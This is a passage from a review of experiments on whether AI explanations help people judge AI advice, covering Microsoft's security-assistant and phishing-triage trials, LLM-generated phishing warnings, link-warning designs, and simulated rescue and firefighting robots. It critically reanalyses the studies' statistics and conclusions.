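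Professionals with the assistant scored 9.74 out of 15 on the questions, compared with 9.07 for those without it, a gain of 7%. Novices gained 35%. Professionals were also 23% faster after the researchers adjusted for differences in accuracy. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment*, a promotional summary of the trial with professionals, calls the results "astounding", which overstates an accuracy gain of two-thirds of a point.

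The largest gain for professionals was in their written summaries, which contained an average of 6.95 of 15 key facts with the assistant and 4.67 without it. Participants could paste in the assistant's own summary. The researchers graded the summaries with a language model, which they did not instruct to look for unsupported claims. A summary that added an invented server to the attack would therefore have lost no marks for content, though checking for such additions is the main task of a human reading AI text.

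Participants' impressions were again more favourable than the measurements. Novices estimated that the assistant had saved them 38 minutes, but the group without it took only five minutes longer. Part of the difference between these figures is explained by people in that group who gave up on difficult questions. Almost all the professionals (97%) wanted to use the assistant again.

Two later trials had the same basic design. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (Bono and Xu, 2024) found that administrators with the assistant were about 35% more accurate and took about 30% less time. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) reports 48% higher accuracy and 43% less time in a trial with 162 people who manage access to company accounts. These trials give fairly good evidence that the products help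 with the chosen tasks. They can't show what the explanations contribute, because they compare a whole product with no product, and the assistant also finds information and proposes answers.

### What analysts did when the phishing agent was wrong

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) comes closer to separating these effects. Microsoft's agent reads emails that employees have reported as suspicious, labels them malicious or harmless, and gives a short rationale. The trial randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails. The control group saw the emails in random order. For the second group, the emails that the agent had labelled malicious came first, but the analysts did not know that an AI had sorted them. The third group saw the emails in the same order as the second, along with the agent's verdict, its rationale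 and a note on its accuracy.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 real emails in the collection, so Bono created some mistakes. For a missed attack, he took a malicious email, changed the verdict to harmless, and added the rationale for a similar genuine email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message received the rationale for a genuine one. Each analyst's queue contained one missed attack and one false alarm. The table compares analysts who saw the agent's verdicts with the control group.

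| Email and agent's verdict | Right without agent | Right with agent | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | 82% | 88% | .367 |
| Harmless, agent right | 65% | 86% | .009 |
| Harmless, agent wrong | 52% | 46% | .568 |
| Malicious, agent wrong | 83% | 54% | .001 |

Analysts in the control group, who worked without the agent, missed 17% of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly called harmless. Analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdict missed 46%. This is strong evidence that professionals over-relied on the agent, because the control group usually recognised the same attacks unaided.

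The agent also helped. In a queue with 19 harmless emails and one missed attack, analysts would correctly clear about four more harmless emails but miss 0.29 more attacks on average. Ignoring the two smaller differences in the table, this is worthwhile only if a missed attack does less damage than about 14 false alarms. An email that steals an administrator's password probably does far more damage than that.

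Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts, because they accepted its false alarms about as often as the control group made the same mistake. But each analyst saw only one false alarm, and the data are compatible with anything from 13 percentage points less acceptance to 25 points more. Analysts did take longer over malicious emails when they had the agent's advice, about 2.8 minutes instead of 1.9. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they match its totals only as minutes.)

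Microsoft's product closes emails that the agent classifies as harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono argues that the trial supports this, since analysts tend to agree with those verdicts. But analysts still caught 54% of the attacks the agent had missed. Based on the figures in the table, analysts who read the whole queue would find about 81% of the malicious emails, compared with 70% if they saw only those the agent had flagged. Reading the 20 unflagged emails would take about 36 minutes and catch half an attack on average. A company could reasonably decide that this is not worth the time, but the analysts' checking was clearly useful.

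In the trial, analysts with the full product found 3.1 to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, depending on the agent's accuracy and the share of malicious emails. Showing analysts only the emails the agent had flagged accounted for 78% to 87% of this gain. The verdict, the rationale and the accuracy note together accounted for the rest.

The trial gave analysts the agent's verdict, its rationale and a note on its accuracy together, so it cannot isolate the effect of the rationale. The verdict was on the main screen, while the rationale was in a separate text file that analysts could leave unopened. According to the note, the agent was right about 95% of the emails it judged harmless, and this alone could have made analysts less careful. When the agent missed an attack, the file contained a rationale chosen to have no obvious conflict with the email. This made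 the test hard, because an agent that makes a real mistake might give a reason that an analyst could recognise as wrong.

The analysts seem to have deferred to AI much more than the Dutch officers did, but the difference is smaller than the papers' conclusions suggest. The officers also followed most of the advice they received. The officers' scenarios were built around strong expectations, such as robbers heading for the motorway, while an analyst may have no firm view of an ordinary-looking email and knows that the agent is nearly always right when it labels an email harmless. Professional judgement probably protects people best when they already have a reason to expect a different answer from the AI's.

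To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers would have to show two groups of analysts the same emails in the same order, with the same verdicts from the agent and the same note on its accuracy, and give only one group the rationale. If each analyst saw one planted error and the rationale reduced missed attacks from 46% to 30%, the study would need about 140 analysts per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Planting more errors per analyst would reduce the number of analysts needed, but it would also make the agent less accurate than the note claimed, and analysts who noticed would check more carefully than they do at work.

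## Controlled experiments with the public: phishing warnings and police reporting

The analysts in Bono's phishing trial judged suspicious emails as part of their job. Most people who receive one are trying to do something else, such as pay a bill or track a parcel, and a warning interrupts them. Software automatically removes the emails it classifies as phishing with high confidence. For less certain cases, it shows a warning and leaves the decision to the user, because automatic deletion would also remove legitimate emails. The warning needs to make a busy user stop, ideally only when the email is actually phishing.

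Phishing warnings are often false alarms because phishing is rare. *Put Your Warning Where Your Link Is* (Petelka, Zou and Schaub, 2019) calculates 1.8 million false alarms a day, from an estimated 269 billion daily emails, of which one in 2,000 is phishing, and an assumed false positive rate of 1.35%. But the paper applies that rate to the phishing emails, whereas a false positive rate is the share of legitimate emails that a detector flags. Applied to the legitimate emails, the rate gives about 3.6 billion false alarms a day, or 27 for every phishing email. A rate of 0.1% would still give about two false alarms for every phishing email.

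Researchers usually measure the effect of a warning by the click-through rate, the share of links that people open. This measures behaviour directly, but a low rate on phishing links can reflect either good judgement or a reluctance to click on anything. Legitimate links help to separate the two. If they carry no warning, the click-through rate shows whether warnings have made people wary of links in general. To test calibrated reliance, meaning whether people follow the software when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, a study must also put false warnings on some legitimate links. A high rate on these links is good because it shows that people notice the software's mistakes.

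### Explanations by experts and by language models

In *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?* (Cau, Desolda and colleagues, 2025), 750 online participants played an office worker trying out a new email program. Two of the 14 emails were phishing. Clicking on a phishing link opened a warning with a short explanation, a button to go back and a less prominent link to continue. The study also included a false warning, which opened when participants clicked the "protect your account" link in a real Facebook email, although the link led to a genuine facebook.com address. The click-through rate is the share of displayed warnings that people ignored, so it covers only people who had already clicked a link in the email.

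Experts had written one set of explanations, and two language models wrote the others. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, and Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that organisations can run on their own computers. Each wrote feature-based and counterfactual versions. For a link that used a numeric address instead of a website name, Claude's feature-based text said that attackers would gain control of the reader's Instagram account, while Llama's said only that the reader might be giving away private information. The counterfactual versions described what a safe link would have looked like.

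| Explanation | Continued to phishing site | Continued to genuine site despite false warning | Understood the warning as "do not continue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, features | about 10% | 9.8% | 74.0% |
| Claude, features | 7.5% | about 14% | 78.0% |
| Llama, features | 14.6% | 14.4% | 74.0% |
| Claude, counterfactual | 10.3% | about 10% | 71.3% |
| Llama, counterfactual | about 14% | about 10% | 74.0% |

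The figures marked "about" are calculated from averages that Cau and colleagues report for combined groups. They give a second figure, 8.9%, for Claude's feature-based text on phishing links, but don't explain why it differs from the first.

None of the differences between individual texts was statistically significant. The clearest, between the two feature-based texts on phishing links, had a p-value of .084. Claude's feature-based explanation still looks best, because people who read it stopped at phishing sites more often, and continued to the genuine site more often, than people who read the experts' text. People who read Llama's counterfactuals seem to have continued to phishing sites more often than to the genuine one.

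The experiment does not establish Cau and colleagues' conclusion that language models can replace experts without any loss of protection. It detected no difference between the experts' text and the generated ones, but that does not show that they work equally well. The data for the experts' text also came from an earlier study, so participants were not randomly assigned to see either that text or a generated one. Finally, two researchers had checked the generated texts by hand, so the results apply to checked texts. An email program that generates a new explanation for every message would have nobody to catch errors such as one smaller model's claim, made during selection, that ".com" was unusual for a company like Amazon.

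Their advice on counterfactuals contradicts their own measure. They recommend counterfactuals where false alarms are common, because people ignored the false warning less often with counterfactuals (10.0%) than with the models' feature-based texts (14.1%). But the warning was wrong, so more clicks on this link are better, as they correctly explain earlier in the paper. On that measure, counterfactuals did slightly worse, if there was any difference (p = .288). The percentages fit 19 clicks in 190 warnings and 27 in 192.

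When a warning is wrong, the explanation for it has to be wrong too. Llama's feature-based explanation described the genuine address as an imitation of the original Facebook link. Claude's counterfactual explanation gave a facebook.com address as an example of a safe link, even though it listed the flagged link as leading to facebook.com too. An attentive reader could have seen that the warning made no sense, but only about one in ten people continued past it.

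Participants rated both of Llama's texts significantly easier to understand than the experts' text. Trust, perceived risk and mental workload did not differ significantly. Cau and colleagues call the combination of clearer text and more clicks a "readability-security paradox", and suggest that warnings should spell out the consequences rather than just be easy to read. Their suggestion is plausible, since more readers of the feature-based texts mentioned a threat to their personal information. But the extra clicks with Llama may be due to chance, so it is too early to call the result a paradox.

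Cau and colleagues did not test a warning without an explanation because Greco and colleagues had already found that explanations reduced clicks on phishing links from 20.8% to 11.8%. That earlier result is better evidence that explanations help than the comparison between Claude, Llama and the experts.

### PhishXplain: teaching people what to look for

An explanation can also help people recognize later phishing sites that the software may miss. *Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (Saha Roy, Torres and Nilizadeh, 2025) presents PhishXplain, a browser extension built for this purpose. It activates when the browser's existing protection, such as Google Safe Browsing, flags a website.

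The extension sends the site's address and code to a program on the user's computer. The program numbers the parts of the page that phishing sites often misuse, such as forms, links and buttons. A small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, then chooses up to four suspicious features from a fixed list of 26 and notes the number of the part where it found each one. In a second step, it completes a ready-made sentence for each feature, for example with the words the site misspelled. The program draws coloured boxes around the suspicious parts, takes a screenshot and shows it next to the sentences. This takes about five seconds.

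Over a month in early 2025, an automated browser visited confirmed phishing sites, and Google Safe Browsing flagged 7,091 of them. PhishXplain explained the warnings for 6,659 of these sites (94%). The researchers checked 500 sites by hand and found that 1,316 of the 1,368 features PhishXplain reported were correct (96%). The 52 errors could each be on a different site, so up to about one warning in ten may have contained a false reason.

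This test counts a feature as correct if it was actually on the page, even if it wasn't why Google flagged the site. The extension doesn't receive Google's reason, which may simply be that the address was on a list. PhishXplain therefore explains why a person should be suspicious, which is probably more useful to someone about to type in a password than Google's actual reason would be.

PhishXplain could do the same after a false alarm. The test included only phishing sites, and the program is designed to find suspicious features on any page it receives. One feature on its list is a request for sensitive information, which would include the password field on a real bank's login page. PhishXplain might well give users convincing reasons to distrust that page.

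In the user study, 150 people first answered questions about online security. They then saw screenshots of four phishing sites, half of them with PhishXplain's explanations and half with Google's general warning, and wrote down why they thought each site was phishing. Finally, they judged eight new sites without any warning. Half of these were legitimate, so the study also tested whether people had merely become more suspicious. It did not measure click-through.

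| New sites judged correctly | After general warnings | After explained warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Four phishing sites | 60% | 87% |
| Four legitimate sites | 65% | 74% |

The gain on phishing sites was significant, and the gain on legitimate sites fell just short of significance (p = .055). There was no sign that the explanations had made people suspicious of everything. This is the best evidence in these experiments that explanations can improve people's judgement as well as their caution. People with little security knowledge benefited most, going from 5.0 to 6.8 correct answers out of eight, though there were only 29 people in this group. The most knowledgeable scored 7.3 or 7.5.

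The test favoured PhishXplain in several ways. Saha Roy and colleagues chose new phishing sites with features that the explanations had just pointed out. Participants judged these sites minutes after seeing the warnings, knew that they were looking for phishing, and had been asked to write about each warning. Someone who sees an explained warning once every few months, while busy with something else, may learn much less from it. Saha Roy and colleagues plan a longer field study and want to add signs that a site is legitimate. Adding these signs seems sensible, since most participants in both groups mistook one of the legitimate sites for phishing.

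### Making people look at the address

Other researchers have left the reasons out of the warning and made the link harder to click. Petelka and colleagues asked 701 online workers to check whether the links worked in ten emails, three of which contained a phishing link. Most of the warnings read "Fake Website, Don't Click!" and showed the link's real address. Forced-attention warnings disabled the link in the email, so anyone who wanted to continue had to click the real address inside the warning.

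| Warning | Clicked on phishing links |
|---|---|
| Next to the link, appears when the mouse is over it, forced attention | 8.7% |
| Full page in the browser, after the click | 11.8% |
| Next to the link, always visible, forced attention | 15.6% |
| Next to the link, appears when the mouse is over it | 30.4% |
| Next to the link, always visible | 33.7% |
| Banner above the email | 44.0% |
| None | 76.7% |

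Forced attention reduced clicks by more than half, whether or not the warning was visible from the start. The full-page browser warning was about as effective, but the task may have contributed to this result. Participants only had to find out whether a link worked, and they could conclude that it didn't when the warning blocked the page.

Participants in every group clicked legitimate links without warnings about equally often, so the warnings had not made people afraid of links in general. But every warning in the experiment was correct, so participants who obeyed all of them without reading the address would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore cannot show whether forced attention makes people examine the address or just obey the warning.

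*Restricting the Link*, by Petelka, Berens and colleagues, reports a later experiment with 1,320 people that helps answer this question. It renames the technique "focused attention" and compares it with a delay of two to five seconds before the link becomes clickable. Such a delay is a mild version of the cognitive forcing tested in laboratories. The 15 emails included three with phishing links and one legitimate email with a false warning.

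People clicked on 87.5% of the phishing links when they saw no warning. They clicked on 38.5% when the warning used focused attention, compared with 49.2% when it did not. They clicked on 42.2% when the warning had a delay, compared with 50.5% when it did not. The length of the delay made no significant difference in the main test, though a further analysis suggested that five seconds might work better. Warnings with both focused attention and a delay had the lowest click rate, 37.5%.

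The paper reports a rate of 42.1% for a plain warning with neither restriction, but this is inconsistent with its other averages. The averages would be consistent if 42.1% were the rate for focused attention alone and the rate for the plain warning were about 59%. The rate for a delay alone would then be about 47%. On these figures, focused attention was somewhat more effective than a delay, and adding a delay to it made little difference.

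There is little sign that either restriction helped people recognise a false warning. With focused attention, 32.8% of people clicked on the wrongly flagged link, fewer than clicked on the real phishing links. With a delay, 41.4% did, about the same as for phishing. If people had used the time or the extra step to examine the address, they should have clicked on the legitimate link much more often. The false warning always came after three correct ones, and people clicked less with each warning they saw, so the order may account for part of the low click rate.

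Focused attention reduced clicks by about a fifth for every kind of phishing address, including gibberish such as hrzzhfs.xyz and addresses containing the company's name, such as westernunion-pay.com. If it worked by making people read the address, it should have helped most when the address was obviously strange. People may simply have hesitated at the extra step. Reading the address helps only those who know the right one. One participant found westernunion-pay.com suspicious but added, "for all I know, that's their actual website."

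The click rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary life, as Petelka and colleagues acknowledge. Checking links was the participants' job, and 59% said they had clicked because they felt safe in a research study. The phishing links also led to the company's real website, and 131 people said this lowered their trust in the warnings or led them to click through later ones. The rates are also much higher than in the 2019 experiment, perhaps because participants were warned only that the link "might be dangerous". For a company choosing between designs, the differences within each experiment are more useful than the rates.

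### Annoyance, and who is in control

People may remove or disable a warning that irritates them. In both link experiments, participants gave similar ratings for intrusiveness whichever warning they had seen. In comments from the later experiment, some people welcomed the delay, but others found it more restrictive than focused attention, especially when they believed the warning was wrong. Two people thought the software was using the delay to check the link, a belief that could lead people to assume the link is safe once the delay ends.

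In *How Johnny Experiences Phishing Warnings*, Pham, Lenzini and Pöhn had 18 people in Luxembourg think aloud while looking at mock-ups of an email and the fake LinkedIn login page it led to. Participants knew the study was about phishing. The study did not measure click-through on phishing or legitimate links, so it shows how people experience warnings and what they say they would do.

In one mock-up, the warning disabled the login until the user clicked another button. Participants' reactions fell into four themes: how obtrusive the extra click was, whether it made them more careful, how aware they were that the decision was theirs, and how they felt about the click. These themes suggest that a rating of intrusiveness alone is not enough, because the same click can remind some people that they have a choice and make others feel that the software has taken it away.

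The warning's position also affected how obtrusive it was. Participants noticed a warning more easily next to the login field, but some found it disruptive there. A warning in the corner of the browser bothered them less, partly because they ignored it. One participant called that corner a "white noise zone". Designers may therefore have to accept some annoyance if they want people to notice a warning.

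When the warning appeared in the inbox instead of on the login page, several participants worried about the software showing it, which was evidently reading their email. One man said this would encourage him to delete the software. He also wanted to know who could install things on his computer, and would have preferred no warning because he thought he could recognise phishing himself. Participants in an experiment can't uninstall the warning, so a design that does very well there may not protect people at home, who can remove it.

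Pham and colleagues also found that people differed over when a warning should appear. Some felt safer with one in the inbox. Others dismissed it there because they saw little harm in opening a link, but said they would not enter their password after seeing the warning on the login page. PhishXplain gives users some control over such choices. It asks for permission to replace the browser's standard warning, and users who refuse can still click an icon to request an explanation.

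### Advice on reporting fraud to the police

People who have lost money online may be victims of a crime, or they may have a dispute with a slow seller that the police can't resolve. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on a Dutch police tool that advises citizens whether to report online fraud, and found that explanations of any form raised citizens' trust.

Explanations had no measurable effect on police officers' trust in the escape-route experiment. They may influence citizens more, because most citizens know little about what legally counts as fraud. However, if every form of explanation raises trust, people may be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content, as Buçinca and colleagues suggested.

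Higher trust is useful when the advice is right. A fraud victim who is told to report the crime is more likely to do so if she trusts the advice, and someone with an ordinary dispute can avoid filing an unnecessary report. There is also a case for explaining the advice whether or not explanations raise trust, because people should be able to find out why a public authority is discouraging them from reporting a crime.

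But trust does harm when the tool wrongly advises a victim against reporting. Suppose the tool tells 24 people not to report, and 8 of them are victims of fraud. Without an explanation, half of the 24 ignore the advice and report anyway. With an explanation, only a quarter report. The police then receive four fewer unnecessary reports, but two more victims don't report the fraud. An evaluation that counts how many people followed correct advice would show an improvement. The two victims would probably not appear in it, because the police have no record of a crime that nobody reported. If the tool learns from past reports, it may keep making the same mistake.

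The phishing experiment by Cau and colleagues hints that people's trust in a warning may not depend on whether it is right. Among people who read Llama's feature-based text, each additional point of trust in the warning went with 56% lower odds of clicking on the genuine Facebook link, which the warning had wrongly flagged. This is one of many results the researchers tested, so it may be due to chance.

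The content of the explanation could matter here, because citizens know what happened to them. If the tool's stated reason for finding no fraud is that the parcel arrived, a woman who received an empty box can see the mistake. A general description of how the police assess such cases might reassure her just as much without giving her anything to correct. To find out which explanations help, researchers would have to give some participants wrong advice and count how many report the fraud anyway.

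## Simulated search, rescue and firefighting exercises

Researchers can't randomly choose which crews get AI explanations at a real fire. Even if they could, no two fires are alike, so they would struggle to tell whether the explanation or the fire had affected the outcome. In a simulator, as in other laboratory experiments, researchers know the right answers and can plant AI errors, such as a drone mistaking a ball for a person. They can also give every participant the same burning building or double the number of alerts. The drawback is that participants sit at a computer and nobody gets hurt if they make a mistake.

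In most of these exercises, drones search for missing people or a robot enters a burning building. Several of the studies are student theses, which usually aren't peer reviewed.

### Drones that report everything at once

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) uses DroneResponse, a system in which several drones search an area largely on their own while a person supervises. The drones fly lower and slower when they detect mist, and start following any person they detect. In the first design, whenever a drone made such a change, a box appeared on the screen to explain what it had noticed, what it was doing and why.

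Twenty-six students from a class on drone software watched recordings of simulated missions and described what they thought was happening. Some recordings contained mistakes, such as a drone following a ball. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or check them all. These students already knew how such drones work and only had to watch, so a supervisor who also had to talk to a rescue team would probably miss more.

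Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then put the video frames behind each detection into the explanation box, so that users could check the detection immediately. This resembles the links from summary to call transcript in the Coast Guard prototype. They also decided to show the full box only when the drone's confidence was below a set threshold. Above the threshold, a coloured border indicates that the drone is acting on its own, and the supervisor can look at its video feed.

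This leaves her with less to read, but if a drone is 95% sure that the ball is a person, she sees only the border and has to find the error in the video herself. The later guidelines partly address this problem by recommending that priority go to explanations of behaviour that could endanger the mission, whatever the drone's confidence.

### Eight rescuers and 100 alerts

Two master's students at Aalborg University in Denmark tested explanations on people whose backgrounds were closer to search and rescue work. Eight men completed the online exercise in May 2023: five from the Danish Emergency Management Agency, one from a drone company and two from an online group for professional drone pilots. Their search and rescue experience ranged from none to 26 years.

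Five simulated drones moved across a map and raised an alert whenever they detected something. Participants opened a photograph with the object in a red frame, compared it with a description of the missing person, and chose to ignore it or mark it for colleagues to inspect. In rounds with explanations, the screen also showed the type of object (human, clothing or trash), its colours and the AI's confidence. Each participant did four rounds of two and a half minutes, with and without explanations, at about 6 and 14 alerts a minute.

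| | Without explanations | With explanations | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per alert | 3.8 s | 3.7 s | .738 |
| Relevant objects wrongly ignored | about 23% | about 44% | .052 |
| Perceived workload (0–100) | 54.2 | 48.5 | .063 |

The students analysed errors on a square-root scale, so the percentages in the middle row are approximate conversions. These percentages suggest that explanations may have made people miss more, which would be alarming in a search for a missing person. However, each round had its own fixed set of photographs. Among the slower rounds, the photographs had the lowest average resolution in the round with explanations and the highest in the round without. Lower resolution could therefore account for some of the extra misses.

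Participants took 3.2 seconds per alert at the faster pace, compared with 4.3 at the slower one (p = .002). They also wrongly ignored more relevant objects, about 41% compared with 25% (p = .103). With only eight participants, this difference in errors could be due to chance. The thesis concludes that the extra speed did not necessarily reduce accuracy, but these results don't show that accuracy stayed the same.

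The students were concerned about over-trust because of the confidence figure. It gave the AI's confidence in the type of object, but participants needed to know whether the object belonged to the missing person. The AI could be 97% confident that a blue jacket was clothing, but the jacket would be irrelevant if the missing man wore black. Participants still rated the figure as the most useful part of the explanation, and one wrote, "I trust the AI probability score quite a lot."

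The students feared that operators might start comparing words with the description and stop looking at the photograph. Their evidence is limited to comments and ratings, because they did not report separately how participants handled alerts the AI got wrong. The concern is still reasonable, since all eight participants preferred the version with explanations even though it did not measurably improve their work. The students suggest showing how well an object matches the missing person's description, which is at least what the operator has to judge.

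### A robot that hands over moral decisions

Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have built a game-like simulation in which a person supervises a firefighting robot. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) reports the largest experiment with this simulation, which tested 72 people. The robot searched 14 offices for victims and fires, and some situations required a morally sensitive decision, such as whether to send firefighters in for a critically injured person.

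The robot estimated how sensitive each decision was and then either made it or handed it to the participant. Verhagen and colleagues developed the estimates with the Rotterdam Fire Brigade and a survey of 54 people. For sending in a rescuer, the formula is

$$M = 6.47 - 0.050R - 1.91T - 0.48D$$

where *M* is the sensitivity, *R* is the number of minutes until the building may collapse, *T* is 1 if the temperature is below the safety threshold, and *D* is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire. *T* and *D* are otherwise 0. With 40 minutes left, a high temperature and a victim far from the source, *M* is 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47.

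Each participant worked with two versions of the robot. The less autonomous version handed over decisions above 3.5, so it would have left this decision to the participant. The more autonomous version had a threshold of 5.0 and would have decided by itself. Participants could always take a decision back from the robot or return it.

All participants saw the estimated sensitivity and who would decide. One group got no further explanation, another saw a SHAP chart of the factors behind the estimate, and a third saw the possible good and bad consequences of both options. Participants who saw the consequences overrode the robot's allocation more often than either of the other groups (p < .05 for each comparison), mostly by taking over decisions that the robot had assigned to itself. The SHAP chart made no detectable difference to how often people intervened.

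Trust ratings did not differ measurably between the three groups, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect. Explanations of consequences may prompt people to act more than a chart does, because they show what could happen to the victim or the firefighters. One participant took a decision back from the agent because "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions."

However, people who take over more decisions don't necessarily make better ones. Verhagen and colleagues found no difference between the explanations in how many victims participants rescued, and most participants rescued everyone. The researchers also wrote the consequences given in the explanations by hand, knowing how the simulated fires worked. A real robot would have to predict them, and a wrong prediction might be just as persuasive.

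Participants also supervised less closely than the researchers hoped. People in the survey became uncomfortable with a machine deciding when a decision's sensitivity reached 4.2. When the more autonomous robot kept decisions at or above that level, participants took over only 27% of the time on average. Only 53% noticed a difference between the two robots, although the less autonomous one handed over 71% of decisions and the other 19%. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer to be more involved, and participants did rate the less autonomous robot as more moral and agree with it more. But only 22 of the 72 participants both noticed the difference and said they preferred that robot.

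An earlier master's thesis from Delft, Zhang's *Using explanations to improve subjective experience of control* (2022), examined whether explanations help people feel in control. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) had studied three ways of dividing moral decisions between people and software, and found that participants felt less in control when the effects of their decisions came late. Zhang therefore added explanations to a simulated rescue task with such delays. The explanations improved participants' understanding of the situation, especially of what would happen next, but did not significantly affect how much control they felt. Participants preferred counterfactual explanations to explanations of consequences in most respects. Verhagen and colleagues did not test counterfactuals, so it is unknown whether these would also lead people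 to take over more decisions.

### Text, charts and general rules

Bachelor's students at Delft used the same firefighting simulation in 2024 to compare other ways of explaining the robot. In *Explainable AI for Human Supervision over Firefighting Robots*, Pietroianu (2024) gave 20 people a bar chart of the factors behind the sensitivity estimate and 20 others the same information in words.

| Average | Bar chart | Text |
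|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (0–7) | 5.37 | 5.89 |
| Trust in the robot's morality (0–7) | 5.05 | 5.73 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1–5) | 3.89 | 4.08 |
| Overrides per person | 0.80 | 1.10 |

The thesis concludes that text improves trust and supervision, but it reports no significance tests. Judging by the averages and the spread of the scores, only the difference in trust in the robot's ability is larger than chance would usually produce (p of about .02). Even that difference may have little to do with the text, because the groups took part one after the other and 14 people in the text group had a degree, compared with 3 in the chart group. The text group was also more inclined to trust technology, as the thesis acknowledges. The evidence for "greater engagement" is weak, since at least half of each group never overrode the robot.

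Pandeva (2024), in *Influence of Global Explanations on Human Supervision and Trust in Agent*, tested explanations that gave general rules for when the robot hands over decisions. The comparison group saw a bar chart for each decision, so the thesis doesn't show whether rules are better than no explanation. Based on the participants' details, these appear to be the same 20 people as Pietroianu's chart group, so anything unusual about them would distort both comparisons.

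Pandeva found no significant difference in trust, satisfaction or overrides. The rules may not have been very informative. One appeared when the robot asked the participant to decide because the sensitivity was above its threshold. According to this rule, that happened "in 30.77% of cases" when the victim was far from the fire and the temperature was high, so the robot would usually have made such a decision itself. The percentage was also calculated by trying possible values in the formula, so it does not show how often this would happen in a fire.

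The thesis suggests that rules and charts are about equally effective, but 20 people per group are too few to establish that. With groups of that size, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, about 0.9 standard deviations. The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

A third bachelor's thesis, *Explainable AI for human supervision over firefighting robots* (Negrilă, 2024), tested explanations that appeared only on request. These did not significantly change the interaction either. Negrilă suggests that trust was already high without them and that the visual explanations may have overloaded people. Showing explanations only on request spares users information they don't want, but they still have to take in what they ask for.

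### Hazards seen through a headset

A mixed-reality headset can display an explanation directly over the thing it describes. *Mixed Reality for Firefighting* (Panner, 2026), a diploma thesis at TU Wien, describes a prototype that detects fire, smoke, extinguishers and alarm systems in the wearer's view. On request, it adds a visual explanation showing which parts of the image led to a detection. Sixteen people tested the prototype in two rounds. Panner compared inspections with and without the headset's help, measuring time taken, mental workload, perceived situational awareness, and ratings of trust and reliability.

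People were faster without the headset in all 13 valid pairs of timings. If the headset made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 8,000 tries. With the headset, perceived awareness was no better on average, and workload was higher in the second round. The comparison covers the headset, the detections and the explanations together, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from the explanations.

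Participants trusted the explanations more than the hazard detections they explained. The ratings don't show whether participants trusted the explanations as accounts of what the system looked at or as confirmation that the detections were correct. The second kind of trust could be dangerous. If the system labels a red pipe as a fire extinguisher and highlights the pipe, a user can see the mistake by checking what is highlighted, but one who takes the highlight as confirmation may believe there is an extinguisher on the wall.

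The prototype also missed hazards, and a visual explanation can't help with a hazard the system never detected. Labels sometimes disappeared and explanations arrived late, which reduced trust further. Panner concludes that explanations cannot make up for unreliable detection. Participants found the explanations helpful when the detections were correct and the display was stable, but a firefighter in smoke can't know in advance when that will be true.

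### Students, games and real crews

Problems that appear in an easy exercise are more likely to carry over to real emergencies than benefits are. If students who know about drones can't follow several explanations at once in a quiet room, a supervisor listening to a radio in a storm will probably struggle too, though experience may teach her what to ignore. But someone who takes moral decisions back from a robot in a game may behave differently when a colleague's life is at risk.

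Nearly all the participants in the experiment by Verhagen and colleagues were under 35, and they were recruited from the university and the researchers' personal contacts. They had little besides the screen to judge the robot by. An experienced firefighter might doubt the robot's choice because of the colour of the smoke, and might need the explanation less or dispute it more. In the survey on robot labels, what first responders wanted to know varied with their experience, and a sample of students can't reveal such differences.

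Experience with computer games may also give some participants an advantage. Zhang found that people who often played them felt more in control of the rescue task. Such exercises may therefore partly measure comfort with games, which is a poor guide to how an experienced fire officer would handle the same screen.

The participants' inexperience matters less in one respect, because few firefighters have supervised an autonomous robot either. According to *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, firefighters still mostly steer their robots by remote control. The Delft experiments simulate a job that hardly exists yet. They can help designers choose what to try with crews, but they can't show how crews will work with an autonomous robot after using it for a year.

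The Delft experiments also made little use of a simulator's main advantage, the chance to plant AI errors. Their robots followed firefighting guidelines and reliably helped to rescue victims, so high trust was reasonable whichever explanation participants saw. A better test would have the robot misjudge some situations, for example by treating a room with a victim as empty, and measure how often participants notice with each kind of explanation. The Microsoft phishing trial used planted errors in this way, with professional analysts as participants.

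Another option is to have people choose between systems. *Explaining autonomous drones* describes exercises in which two AI-controlled drones could deliver supplies in the mountains, and users had to decide which was better for each mission. People can't succeed at this simply by following the AI, because they first have to decide which AI to follow. A fire service could add a similar task to its existing simulated emergency training to find out whether explanations help the crews who would use them.

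## Observation and trials in working organisations

At work, an AI prediction often goes through several people before anyone acts on it, and the person who reads the explanation may not be the one who makes the final decision. Field studies can show how people handle predictions amid interruptions, old habits and colleagues with other priorities. Only a few such studies exist, and they either follow a handful of people or test an AI system that gives no explanations.

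### Burglary predictions in North Rhine-Westphalia

Every Monday or so, a police unit called SKALA in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia predicts which residential quarters face a higher risk of burglary. Analysts in regional police departments evaluate the predictions and forward them, and patrol officers are then supposed to spend more time in the marked areas. SKALA has no software that explains its predictions. *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing* (Beer, Mindlin and colleagues) describes how four of these analysts, from three departments, tried such software in their own offices in early 2025.

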